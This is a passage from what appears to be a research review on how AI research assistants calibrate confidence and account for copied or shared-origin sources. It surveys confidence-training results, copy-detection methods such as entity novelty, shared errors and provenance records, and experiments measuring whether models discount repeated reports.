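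DualStake did better, with a Brier score of 0.220 and right answers ranked above wrong ones 71% of the time. Its model got 37.5% of answers right on average, and stating that figure as the confidence every time would have scored 0.234. Stating the model's accuracy on the set each question came from, with no other information about the question, would have scored 0.211. The trained confidence was therefore more accurate than one overall base rate, but slightly less accurate than a separate base rate for each question set. An evaluation that leaves out the comparison with separate base rates can make trained confidence look much better than it is.

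### From short questions to rare judgements

Nearly all of this training uses short questions whose answers a program can check, while people ask research assistants questions that have no answer key. The improvements only partly carry over to new tasks. In the table, the starting point for RLCR is a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the starting point for Rewarding Doubt is the model before training.

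| Method | Training task | Calibration error on that task | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | questions with missing evidence | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 (average of six sets) |
| RLCR | mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 (average of five sets) |
| Rewarding Doubt | trivia | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.11 (medicine), 0.28 → 0.29 (common sense) |

An error of 0.21 is less than half the error after ordinary training, but seven times RLCR's error on the task it was trained on. Damani and colleagues also found that on new tasks the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

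A good record on easy questions can mislead even without special training. Sánchez found that GPT-5.6-sol looked very well calibrated on a chart-reading quiz, where it stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. On the financial questions, it stated nearly the same confidence but was right about 80% of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports on a more unusual task, in which six frontier models judged an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

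An assistant's overall record can hide overconfidence on questions where the sources are copies. Suppose an assistant states 80% confidence in many claims. Three quarters of the claims rest on independent sources, and 90% of those are true. The rest are based on copies of one source, and only 50% of those are true. Overall, 80% of the claims are true, so the assistant is calibrated overall, but its stated confidence is 30 points too high for the claims based on copies. A good overall record could also have hidden the problem with the 2002 estimate on Iraq, because most of the agencies' high-confidence judgements may have had better sources than one engineer. The remedy is to score questions with shared origins separately, and to do the same for questions where someone may have planted evidence.

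Training on the Brier score also does little to correct mistakes about rare events. Suppose the true probability of an accident is 1% and the assistant states 0.1%. This mistake adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, but someone who should act at any probability above 0.2% would wrongly fail to act. The same mistake adds 0.014 to the expected logarithmic score, which makes that score the better choice for training on rare events. Checking such small probabilities still takes a great many cases under any score.

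The objection that each judgement is one of a kind is weaker. The 123 world events that the superforecasters predicted had little in common, but researchers could still score the forecasts together because the questions were fixed in advance and had clear outcomes. No single event can prove an estimate of 24% wrong, but if an assistant gives that estimate for many events, researchers can check whether about 24% of them happen.

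Contested judgements often have no clear outcome. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* describes an agent that divides a report into narrower questions so that it can use confidence training from short question answering. On a benchmark of difficult research questions, the agent's normalised calibration error was 0.34, only slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36. Even well-calibrated parts do not guarantee a calibrated conclusion. If a conclusion requires ten claims to be true and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is 35% likely if the claims are independent and 90% likely if they are always true or false together. Combining the parts therefore requires estimating how much the claims depend on each other, as on the Bayesian view. When nobody will ever learn the outcome, a strict version of the empirical view leaves no number to trust, and a calculation with visible assumptions seems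 better than no estimate.

An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers would collect questions about future events and prepare two equally large sets of documents for each question, one from separate origins and one made mostly of rewritten copies. One assistant would learn to state its confidence from past outcomes alone, with a reward such as RLCR's. Another would calculate a probability with an explicit formula for dependence, after fitting $\rho$ to the same past outcomes. A simple program would state the base rate for each type of question. The test would include whole subjects left out of the training, such as public health or weapons programmes.

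The studies described here don't make this comparison. The most informative result would be the Brier score on questions from the omitted subjects, reported separately for copied and independent documents. If the outcome-trained assistant scored better there in both conditions, there would be little reason to require an explicit calculation. If it did well on familiar subjects but scored worse than the formula on copied documents in new ones, its record would be a poor guide to the cases where double counting matters most. If neither assistant did better than the base rate, a decision-maker would have no reason to prefer either one's number to the base rate.

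## Whether shared origin can be detected from the reports

A formula for dependence helps only if the assistant knows which documents to group. Shao and colleagues described in the prompt how the reports in their artificial worlds depended on each other, but web pages rarely include this information. If an assistant could infer shared origins from the text alone, it would have most of what the Bayesian view requires and would seldom need the cautious view's wide ranges. Otherwise, it has to guess how to group the documents before applying the formula.

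### Why the text alone can't settle it

Bara's proof that no rule based on the reports alone can be right both for copies and for independent reports is short. Take the earlier pair of reports, each right 70% of the time, that support a claim with even prior odds. If one is a copy of the other, the probability of the claim is 70%. If they are independent, it is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 84.5\%$$

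The two reports look the same in both cases, so any rule based only on them must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is the midpoint, about 77%, which is off by 7.2 points in each case. Picking an answer at random doesn't reduce the average error below that in both cases. The proof also assumes that the reader knows how reliable the reports are, which an assistant usually doesn't.

A good guess is still possible. Suppose copying and independence are initially equally likely. Copies always agree, while independent reports of this quality agree only 58% of the time, so agreement raises the probability of copying to 63%. The best single answer is then 75%, which is calibrated over many such pairs even though it is too high for copies and too low for independent reports. Real reports also contain names, phrases and mistakes that can be evidence for or against a shared origin. The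 theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of reports, but finding out how well such clues work in practice requires experiments.

### Counting reports and comparing their wording

The memos in Bara's experiments described invented companies, so a model could not have learned the answers in training. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. A small language model had to calculate the total.

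When Bara combined 32 reports on one memo as if they were independent, only about a quarter of the 95% intervals contained the company's true revenue, and the typical error was about 5.5 times as large as the calculation implied. Bara then used 16 reports and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, intervals that assumed independence contained the true value 40.0% of the time, and intervals that allowed for the shared memo contained it 86.0% of the time. The second figure was still below 95% mainly because readings by one model also share errors. When each report had its own memo, both calculations reached 92.7%, so the number of reports did no harm in that case.

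A program might have been able to work out the number of memos by comparing the reports. One common approach turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups texts whose embeddings are close. Bara tried this on sets of four reports that came from either one memo or four. After the model gave its estimates, a program replaced the model's explanations with standard text, worded either similarly or differently across the four reports.

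Changing the wording from similar to different raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Going from one memo to four raised it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a cut-off chosen on separate data, the method wrongly merged 62% of pairs from different memos when their wording was similar, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs from the same memo when their wording differed. No other cut-off brought the larger of the two error rates below 85%.

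The test was deliberately hard. The replacement text described the task in general terms and left out the memo's figures, so the method had little but wording to compare. Real copies usually share more detail. The experiment shows that similar wording can badly mislead an assistant about origin, but news articles give a better idea of how often it would face the problem.

### Copies in the news

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched for near-copies among 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their program compared five-word sequences in the first 2,000 characters of each article and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many of the near-copies. The articles also date from before language models made rewriting easy.

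Most of these copies had ordinary causes. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and eight reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. After the researchers removed lines that appeared in at least 20 articles, 97% of the remaining links in the sample were correct.

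When the researchers removed an article's agency credit and first line and cut its last 30%, the program still linked the result to the original 92% of the time. But when they asked a language model to retell 200 articles in its own words, the program linked none of them to the originals, whichever of three models did the rewriting.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried comparing content instead of wording. A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who covers the event separately tends to find new ones. If $E(o)$ is the set of named entities and quotations in the earlier report and $E(r)$ the set in the later one, the novelty of the later report is

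$$\frac{|E(r)\setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

A report's novelty is the share of its items that the earlier report doesn't contain. The researchers treated a report as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4, a threshold they had set in advance.

| Later report | Share flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details added | 74% |
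| Journalist's article based on the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The low detection rate for journalists' articles matters most for a research assistant. A journalist who starts from a press release often adds a name or number, which makes the test classify the article as new reporting. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of these articles, but would also flag 5% of the independent ones. Comparing five-word sequences ranked these pairs better than comparing entities, because some journalists had kept long passages from the release. An assistant should therefore use both methods, though nobody has validated a cut-off for the combination on such articles.

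The test is much more informative when it finds a link than when it doesn't. The journalists' articles and independent reports in the table come from 163 pairs that two of the researchers labelled by hand, and 39% of those pairs shared a source. The test flagged 12 pairs, of which 11 shared a source. Of the 151 it didn't flag, 34% did, so the lack of a flag only slightly lowered the chance of a shared source.

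In the running example, the assistant has traced nine of the twelve passages to one press release and gives the claim a probability of 24%. Suppose it runs the entity test on the other three passages and finds no link. If any copies among them would be by journalists, the probability rises only to about 26%. If they would be rewrites by a model like phi4, it rises to about 35%. Both figures assume that the test misses each copy independently. The assistant may not know how much weight to give the negative result, because that depends on who would have written the copies.

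### Shared mistakes

Database researchers have studied a different clue, shared mistakes. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) looked for copying between sources that list many of the same facts, such as who wrote each book. Accurate sources will often agree without copying. But a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources will seldom make the same mistake.

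Their model starts with a prior probability of copying and updates it for each item that both sources list. Suppose, as in the researchers' main test, that independent sources are wrong about 20% of items, each item has 100 possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. A shared true value then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared false value by about 400, and a disagreement by 0.2. If the prior probability of copying is 20%, ten shared true values raise it to 61%, while nine shared true values and one shared false value raise it to 99.8%.

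Shared errors are good evidence of a common origin largely because there are many possible mistakes. If only one wrong answer is possible, as with a yes-or-no claim, a shared error multiplies the odds of a common origin by just 4.2. An assistant can therefore learn little about whether twelve passages share an origin from their agreement on a conclusion. It can learn much more if five of them misspell a name in the same way or repeat the same wrong date.

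To use shared errors, however, the assistant has to know which values are wrong, and to find that out it may need to know who copied whom. Dong and colleagues' program repeatedly estimates which values are true, uses those estimates to look for copiers, and gives likely copiers less weight in the next estimate. A related paper, *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), adds another clue. If a source's accuracy on the items it shares with another source is much higher or lower than on its other items, it has probably copied the shared items.

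The researchers tried their method on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results for 100 books against the covers. The most common list was correct for 71% of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and allowing for differences in accuracy and similar spellings as well raised it to 89%. The gain is smaller when the copied source is good. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) reports that removing suspected copies from a set of stock-market sites raised the share of correct majority values only from 90.8% to 92.3%.

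A research assistant has less data for detecting copying than the bookstore study had. The study checked for copying only between stores that listed at least ten of the same books, while twelve passages from a web search may share only one claim. The assistant could compare other pages from the same sites, but that takes time and may not reveal who copied this particular claim. Partial copying is also hard to detect. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, about 500 false sources were needed to overturn one true value when they copied 80% of their entries from each other, but only six were needed when they copied half.

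Some later methods use more than a single snapshot of the data. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes programs that infer copying from how sources update their entries over time, and others that use records of who follows and retweets whom on Twitter. Such records can distinguish cases that look the same from the reports alone.

### What provenance records can add

In medicine, reviewers use clinical trial registration numbers to link papers that report the same trial. The migraine drug erenumab, for instance, has a main report from a trial named STRIVE, a later analysis of the same trial, and a report from a separate trial named ARISE. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the main report and asked which of the other two came from an independent trial. The model answered correctly ten times out of ten, and did equally well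 on two similar cases. However, recognising a shared trial doesn't guarantee that a model will discount the repeated evidence.

Few fields have such numbers, so people often have to combine weaker records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects failures of AI agents from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and press reports. Its curator linked reports of the same incident by identifiers, shared sources or quotations, dates and titles, and reviewed every proposed link by hand. Similarly, an assistant can trace each page's citations back to the earliest document it can find and treat pages that lead to the same document as one group.

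Publication times can rule out one direction of copying without showing that two pages are independent. A page from Monday can't be a copy of a page that first appeared on Tuesday, but both may draw on a press release from Sunday. The timestamps also have to be trustworthy, since a website can backdate its pages.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes a standard for cameras and editing programs to attach a cryptographically signed history to a file. Any later change to the file or its history breaks the match between them. The history of a picture made from several others lists them as ingredients and includes their own histories. An assistant could use these lists to see that two pictures descend from the same photograph. The standard also includes a list of trusted timestamp authorities (C2PA, 2025). Canon (2026) now offers news organisations a system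 that records provenance from the moment a camera takes a picture.

These histories are voluntary and can be incomplete. Someone can edit a file in a program that doesn't support the standard, or remove the history altogether. A valid signature also doesn't show that the content is true, and occasionally the signed history is false. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack used a flaw in a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature for an AI-generated picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon revoked the certificates, but that the available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default and still accepted the picture.

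Unsigned statements about origin are weaker still. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to a piece of evidence, even if nothing authenticates the claim. Anyone who controls the text can therefore give it more weight by naming a suitable source. Rewarding independent sources adds to the incentive to misstate origin, because a person with one source can gain influence by presenting it as several. Some people, such as journalists, have good reasons to keep their sources secret but may still want to show that two reports have different ones. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs might make this possible, but leaves the design as an open problem.

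Even complete and honest records can't prove that two reports are independent. Two surveys may sample the same unusual population, two sensors may respond to the same interference, and two analysts may have heard the same rumour without writing it down. Records also don't show whether an origin is reliable. Perfect records would have linked almost 100 reports on Iraq to one source, Curveball, but they wouldn't have shown that he was lying.

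Records and text comparison are therefore better at revealing a shared origin than at ruling one out. An assistant that finds no link should still assign some probability to copying, unless it has positive evidence that the reporters gathered their information separately.

### How good detection needs to be

When an assistant misses a copy, it counts that copy as a separate origin. Suppose all twelve passages come from one document, so the right probability is 14%. If the assistant catches each of the eleven duplicates 92% of the time, it will still count three or more origins in about 22% of such cases. It will then state at least 27%, and the decision-maker with the 25% threshold will wrongly act. To keep that risk below 5%, the assistant would have to catch about 97% of duplicates. If it caught only 17%, it would typically count ten origins and state about 86%.

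This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but Metales and colleagues found that they cluster. They generated ten rewrites of each of 20 articles. The entity test missed at least one rewrite for 15% of the articles, compared with the 46% expected if misses were independent. Serious errors may therefore be rarer than calculated, but larger when they occur.

Wrongly merging independent reports does less damage at the rates measured so far. If the twelve passages are independent and the test wrongly links 1% of pairs, it will make at least one false link about half the time, and one false link lowers the probability from 94% to 91%. But the 1% rate comes from only 100 independent pairs, so the true rate could be as high as 5%, which would mean about three false links and a probability of around 81%.

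To show that detection is good enough to use, researchers would need to test it on passages that assistants have retrieved for real questions and whose origins are known from outside the text. News-agency feeds, press-release archives and trial registries could establish those origins. Labels based on reading alone are less reliable. When two of the news researchers independently labelled 250 pairs of articles, they disagreed on 25 and agreed that another 22 were unclear. Researchers should report separate error rates for reprints, journalists' adaptations and rewrites by current models, as well as how often the assistant correctly counts the origins in a whole set.

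The researchers should also fix the detector's settings before they collect the test cases. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) did this for a program that checks where the numbers in AI-written papers came from. A check that only looked for a matching value accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that could not be traced to their stated source. A stricter version, with settings fixed before anyone labelled the claims, approved 85 of 211 claims, and 78 of those 85 were traceable. A detector of shared origins could also be useful while leaving many passages unresolved, provided the links it did report were nearly always right.

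The last step would be to compare Brier scores for three sets of probabilities on claims with known outcomes: one using the detected origins, one using the true origins, and one treating every untraced passage as a possible copy. Detection would be good enough if the first set scored almost as well as the second and clearly better than the third, including on subjects not used to develop the detector.

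## Whether models discount shared origin when they can see it

An assistant that knows which passages share an origin, because a detector or a trial register has linked them, still has to give them the right weight. Shao and colleagues built their artificial worlds to isolate this step. The prompt contained everything needed to calculate the correct probability, so any error came from how the model weighed the reports.

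### A test with an exact answer

The question in each world is whether a hidden state is 1 or 0, and the prior probability of 1 is 25%, 50% or 75%. Each of the two sources takes one reading of the state, which is right with probability $a$. Each source then gives three reports, and each report reverses the reading with probability $e$. In every world, a single report has a 65% chance of being right, but the correlation $\rho$ between reports from the same source is 0 (separate errors), 0.3, 0.6 or 1 (copies).

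At $\rho=0.3$, for example, $a$ is 0.749 and $e$ is 0.199. Three reports from one source that all say 1 then have the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{a(1-e)^3+(1-a)e^3}{(1-a)(1-e)^3+ae^3}\approx 2.87$$

Three independent reports would have a ratio of 6.4, and three copies a ratio of 1.86.

The prompt stated the prior, $a$, $e$, $\rho$ and the origin of every report. Four models estimated the probability of state 1 in 2,976 worlds. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer in 2,974 of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted. GPT-6 Luna stayed close to the prior and repeated it in more than half of its answers.

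Shao and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source. The table shows the probability those weights imply when the prior is 50% and all six reports are 1. The figures for Haiku and Luna are approximate because a single weight describes their answers only loosely.

| ρ | Exact | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
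| 0 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 89% | 96% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 83% | 94% | 72% |
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 97% | 54% |

Haiku did worst when the reports were plain copies. It weighted three copies as much as 2.9 independent reports, even though the prompt explained how the reports arose.

Opus and Sol also distinguished copies from new reports. In 240 worlds, the researchers filled one slot with a new report, a word-for-word copy of an earlier one, or a paraphrase of it. Both models changed their estimates by exactly the right amount for the new report and treated the copy and the paraphrase alike. The prompt identified copies and paraphrases by their origin numbers, so the experiment did not test whether the models could detect them unaided.

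Model strength may not fully explain the difference, because the models also ran with different settings. Opus and Sol could reason at low effort before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off. Haiku could still write out some working in its answer. In a later run on 998 of the worlds, the researchers told the models not to show any reasoning. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75. The runs took place at different times, which could also have affected the results, but the lost working is the more likely cause. Two open models under the same restriction, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave three copies the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 independent reports, respectively. A research assistant that reads many passages and states a probability without working it out may therefore over-count copies, even if the same model could do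 the calculation.

### Why counting once helps one model and hurts another

The count-once instruction told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Following this rule exactly still produces some error, which a program can calculate without running a model. The table compares that error with Haiku's, both measured as the average squared distance from the exact probability.

| ρ | The rule itself | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with the instruction |
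|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Haiku followed the rule closely, so the instruction replaced Haiku's own error with the rule's. This made Haiku less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies, with the crossover somewhere between $\rho=0.3$ and $\rho=0.6$. Opus and Sol had almost no error without the rule, so it could only make them less accurate, except at $\rho=1$, where it gives the exact answer and changed nothing.

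A model can benefit from an instruction without following it. With independent reports, the instruction reduced Luna's error from 0.079 to 0.065. Yet Luna gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the prior. The instruction seems to have moved Luna's answers away from the prior in roughly the right direction. At the other three levels of dependence, Luna's gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

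Much of the harm comes from keeping the earliest report rather than from giving each source one vote. Suppose the prior is 50% and two of each source's three reports are 1. The exact probability is 78%. But if each source's dissenting report came first, which happens one time in nine, the earliest-report rule gives 22%. Taking each source's majority avoids this. Its error is 0.019 when the reports are independent, less than half that of the earliest-report rule, and 0.001 at $\rho=0.6$.

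Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note explaining that a copy or rewording adds no new information, that other reports from the same source may add some, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. The note never raised the error of any of the four models by more than 0.0002 at any level. But it helped little where help was most needed. With plain copies, it lowered Haiku's error by 0.003, while the instruction to count once lowered it by 0.030. Listing the reports under source headings made little difference on average.

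Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the note if they don't know how a model handles repeated reports, and the stricter rule if they have measured serious over-counting.

### When the dependence comes only in words

Real documents don't come with a value for $\rho$. In another later run, Shao and colleagues withheld $a$, $e$ and $\rho$ and described the dependence in words, using one of four levels. The models still had the prior and the 65% reliability. Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 worlds and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 when given all three values.

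The standard behind this apparent collapse was very strict. A match had to be within 0.1 points of the exact answer, which depended on numbers the models no longer had. At $\rho=0.3$, Opus gave three agreeing reports an average weight of 1.86 independent reports, while the correct weight is 1.70. With even prior odds and six agreeing reports, that difference raises the probability from 89% to 91%. So at this level, the description was enough for Opus to discount by roughly the right amount. However, the four levels formed an ordered scale, and everyday phrases such as "partly based on the same data" would probably leave more room for error.

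### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Shao and colleagues' prompts focused on how the reports were related. Krishna and colleagues tested prompts in which that relation was only one feature of the documents. They used the three drug questions where GPT-5.5 had picked out the independent trial every time. In separate calls, they gave it the original trial report and a second paper on the same trial, and asked for a combined judgement of the evidence. GPT-5.5 marked the second paper as independent corroboration in all five calls on each question.

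In all 45 calls across nine questions, the model recognised exact repeats and other additions that changed nothing. It erred when a new paper had a different title and analysis but the same patients. For a research assistant, this mistake is more worrying than counting a duplicate page twice, because a later analysis of a trial looks like a new study.

Another difference between the two tasks is that asking which paper is independent directs the model to the trial names and numbers, while asking for an overall judgement doesn't. The calls were also separate, so GPT-5.5 couldn't see its own correct answer when it combined the evidence. Krishna and colleagues didn't test whether including that answer in the second prompt would help.

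Giving the model information about how the papers were related did help. On one of the three questions, the researchers told GPT-5.5 either that the two papers came from one trial or that papers from one trial are not independent. With either statement, the model avoided the error in all five calls. On two further questions, about HIV treatment and lung cancer, they added trial identifiers and an instruction to combine the evidence by trial. The error fell from 4 out of 5 calls to none on both questions, and the model still credited the separate trial every time.

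Smaller models often failed even with this help. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B still treated the same-trial paper as independent in 5 out of 5 calls on both further questions. Ministral 3 8B improved from five errors to none on the lung cancer question, but gave no valid answers on the HIV question.

These are few cases, and repeated calls on one question show how consistently a model answers it more than whether the result holds for other questions. The measure was also the label a model chose in a structured answer, and a model that wrongly chooses "independent corroboration" might still raise its probability only slightly.

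Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found the same gap with a different kind of information, the sources' track records. They gave 13 models 500 scenarios in which two sources disagreed, then swapped the track records to see whether the models' choices changed. Many models could identify the source with the better record almost every time. On the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records never changed its choice. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time, and the swap always reversed its choice.

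Zhang and colleagues also varied whether reports came from separate observations or the same one. The table shows by how many percentage points each change shifted the models' choices.

| Model | Swapping the sources' track records | Making the evidence independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 55 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 1 |
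| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Sol almost ignored independence in these scenarios, while the later GPT-6.1 Sol weighed it perfectly in Shao and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because the scenarios here required a choice between two answers and gave no numbers for weighing a good record against independent evidence. A model that always sides with the source with the better record will show no effect of independence, even if independence would have changed the probability it assigned. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the table shows what influenced each model's choices, not how well it judged.

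The choice also depends on whether the model is given a principle for weighing the facts. Zhang and colleagues put the facts into a structured record and compared models' responses with and without such a principle. Adding it made two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters more responsive to track records, by 39 and 47 points. It did not make a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model more responsive to them, but it changed how that model treated the origin of the evidence.

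*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* partly explains why a model might fail to use something it knows. The researchers had twelve models check a proposed answer in one trial and use it in another. In logic puzzles, models adopted between 93% and 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected as invalid. In a Llama model, the researchers could read the result of the check from the model's internal activity, but changing that signal had little effect on the final answer. In a Gemma model, changing the equivalent signal did affect the answer. A model can therefore hold a correct judgement that has little or no influence on what it decides. The study concerned the validity of single answers, so whether models fail to use knowledge of shared origin in the same way is still an open question.

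### Copies and rewordings as confirmation

Metales and colleagues tested this with news reports, asking four models to judge 80 false claims. The claims were about invented people, so the models had no information about them beyond the reports in the prompt. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share they accepted when the prompt contained one report, three identical copies from different outlets, or three differently worded reports. For the last two columns, the prompt also included a note explaining that the copies or rewordings all came from one story.

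| Model | One report | Three copies | Three rewordings | Copies with note | Rewordings with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 36% |

If copies add no evidence, three should be no more persuasive than one. For Llama and phi4, three were much more persuasive, and the note did not significantly change the effect of copies. Gemini Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report, so copies could make little difference.

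Gemini Pro discounted identical copies fairly well without help, since the rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim supported by three differently worded copies. This is the case that matters for web searches, where text is easy to rewrite and an assistant may find many versions of the same story.

When the note accompanied identical copies, Gemini Pro discounted them too much. It rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% after a single report without the note. Part of this drop came from forcing it to choose between true and false. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies, and none after three copies with the note, where it answered "unsure" every time. Acceptance with the note was still below the single-report level, but by 11 points instead of 64. Gemini Pro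 seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story as well as information about the number of sources.

A plain table of origins had a similar effect. When the prompt listed each report's outlet and original source, without saying what to conclude, Gemini Pro accepted 1% of the claims, Gemini Flash 49% and Llama 42%. Phi4 still accepted 88%. For Flash and Llama, the table worked better than the explicit note.

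The smaller models mostly reacted to surface features. Llama accepted 71% of claims when three copies came from three outlets and none when all three came from one outlet. Phi4 accepted 62% when all three copies came from one outlet, compared with 21% for a single report, so it responded to repetition as well as the number of outlets. An assistant built on such a model will give a press release more weight the more sites post it.

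A user may not be able to tell from a model's stated confidence that repetition has changed its answer. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer while its stated confidence stayed nearly the same. No model's average confidence changed by more than 0.079 in any condition.

### Weaker effects that are not discounting

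Not every study finds that repetition is so powerful. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that successive messages usually had less than their full combined effect. This can look like proper discounting, but the study's own formula suggests another explanation. When a message proposes an answer, the model's log-odds for that answer change roughly as follows:

$$\text{new log-odds}=w\times\text{old log-odds}+t$$

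Here $t$ is the message's effect on the model's belief, and $w$ is the weight the model gives its prior belief. Under Bayes' rule, $w$ is 1. On arithmetic questions, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model starts at log-odds of 0, $w$ is 0.5, and the same rule applies to each message in turn. The first message moves the model to $t$ and the second moves it to $1.5t$, so the second adds only half as much. It adds less because the model underweights its earlier evidence. The formula doesn't include origin, so a second message from an unrelated source would also add half as much. The model would therefore give copies too much weight and independent reports too little.

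To show that a model discounts shared origin, a study has to compare copies with independent evidence of the same quality. This requirement also applies to a puzzling result from Metales and colleagues, in which phi4 accepted 90% of claims after three copies but only 50% after ten. Phi4 may have treated ten identical reports as suspicious, but 50% was still more than double its rate for one report. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop, because phi4 accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

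Models can also underweight good evidence when a prompt draws attention to sources. Shao and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' *Copies or Sources?* (2026), which found that statements about sources could reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. For a claim near 50%, that is one to three percentage points, far less than the damage from the instruction to count each source once.

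### How many records the model sees

A model can give the same text more weight when it is split into several records. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, cut a single document into four passages of 40 words and gave them to a model either as one record or as four. Using four records raised the probability the model gave to the answer the passages supported, compared with the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points.

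The opposite mistake was about as serious. When four passages came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. In a stricter version, every prompt had six slots and the same length, and only the number of filled slots differed. The effect had the same direction in every test.

Liu and colleagues tested four small models, with about four to eight billion parameters, so stronger models may be less sensitive. The result still matters for building research assistants, because software usually cuts long pages into chunks before a model sees them. If it labels each chunk as a separate record, one long document can outweigh several short ones from independent sources.

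Metales and colleagues made use of this sensitivity by linking copies with a detector and showing each judge only the earliest report from each linked group. In a simulated stream of news, the four judges then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims. The researchers also tested two judges on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from around 60% to 9% when the reports were copies and to 14% when they were rewrites, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Llama improved about as much on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

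Phi4 had not used either the note or the table of origins, so removing copies worked far better for it than explaining them. Removal depends on how accurately the detector finds copies, however, and it shares a weakness with the instruction to count once, because new information in a linked report never reaches the judge. Liu and colleagues suggest merging each group into one record that drops the repeated passages and keeps the rest, which would avoid some of that loss.

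### What separates success from failure

Model strength seems to limit how much a prompt can help. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their judgements when told that reports shared an origin, while Qwen3-4B and phi4 mostly did not. But even GPT-5.5, which recognised the shared trials without help, counted them twice until the prompt stated how the papers were related or told it to combine them by trial.

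Numbers matter most for getting the size of the discount right. Opus and Sol were almost perfect when given numbers and moderately accurate when given a verbal scale. Gemini Pro, which got neither, gave no weight to three identical copies once a note identified them as one story. Numbers are not sufficient, though, because Haiku and Luna had the same ones as Opus and Sol and still got the size wrong.

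The form of the prompt affected every kind of model, but in different ways. Small models changed their answers when the number of records or outlets changed, even if the evidence was the same. In stronger models, the form mostly determined whether they applied what they could already recognise. Room to reason may matter as much as any of these, but no study here varied it while keeping the model, documents and instructions fixed.

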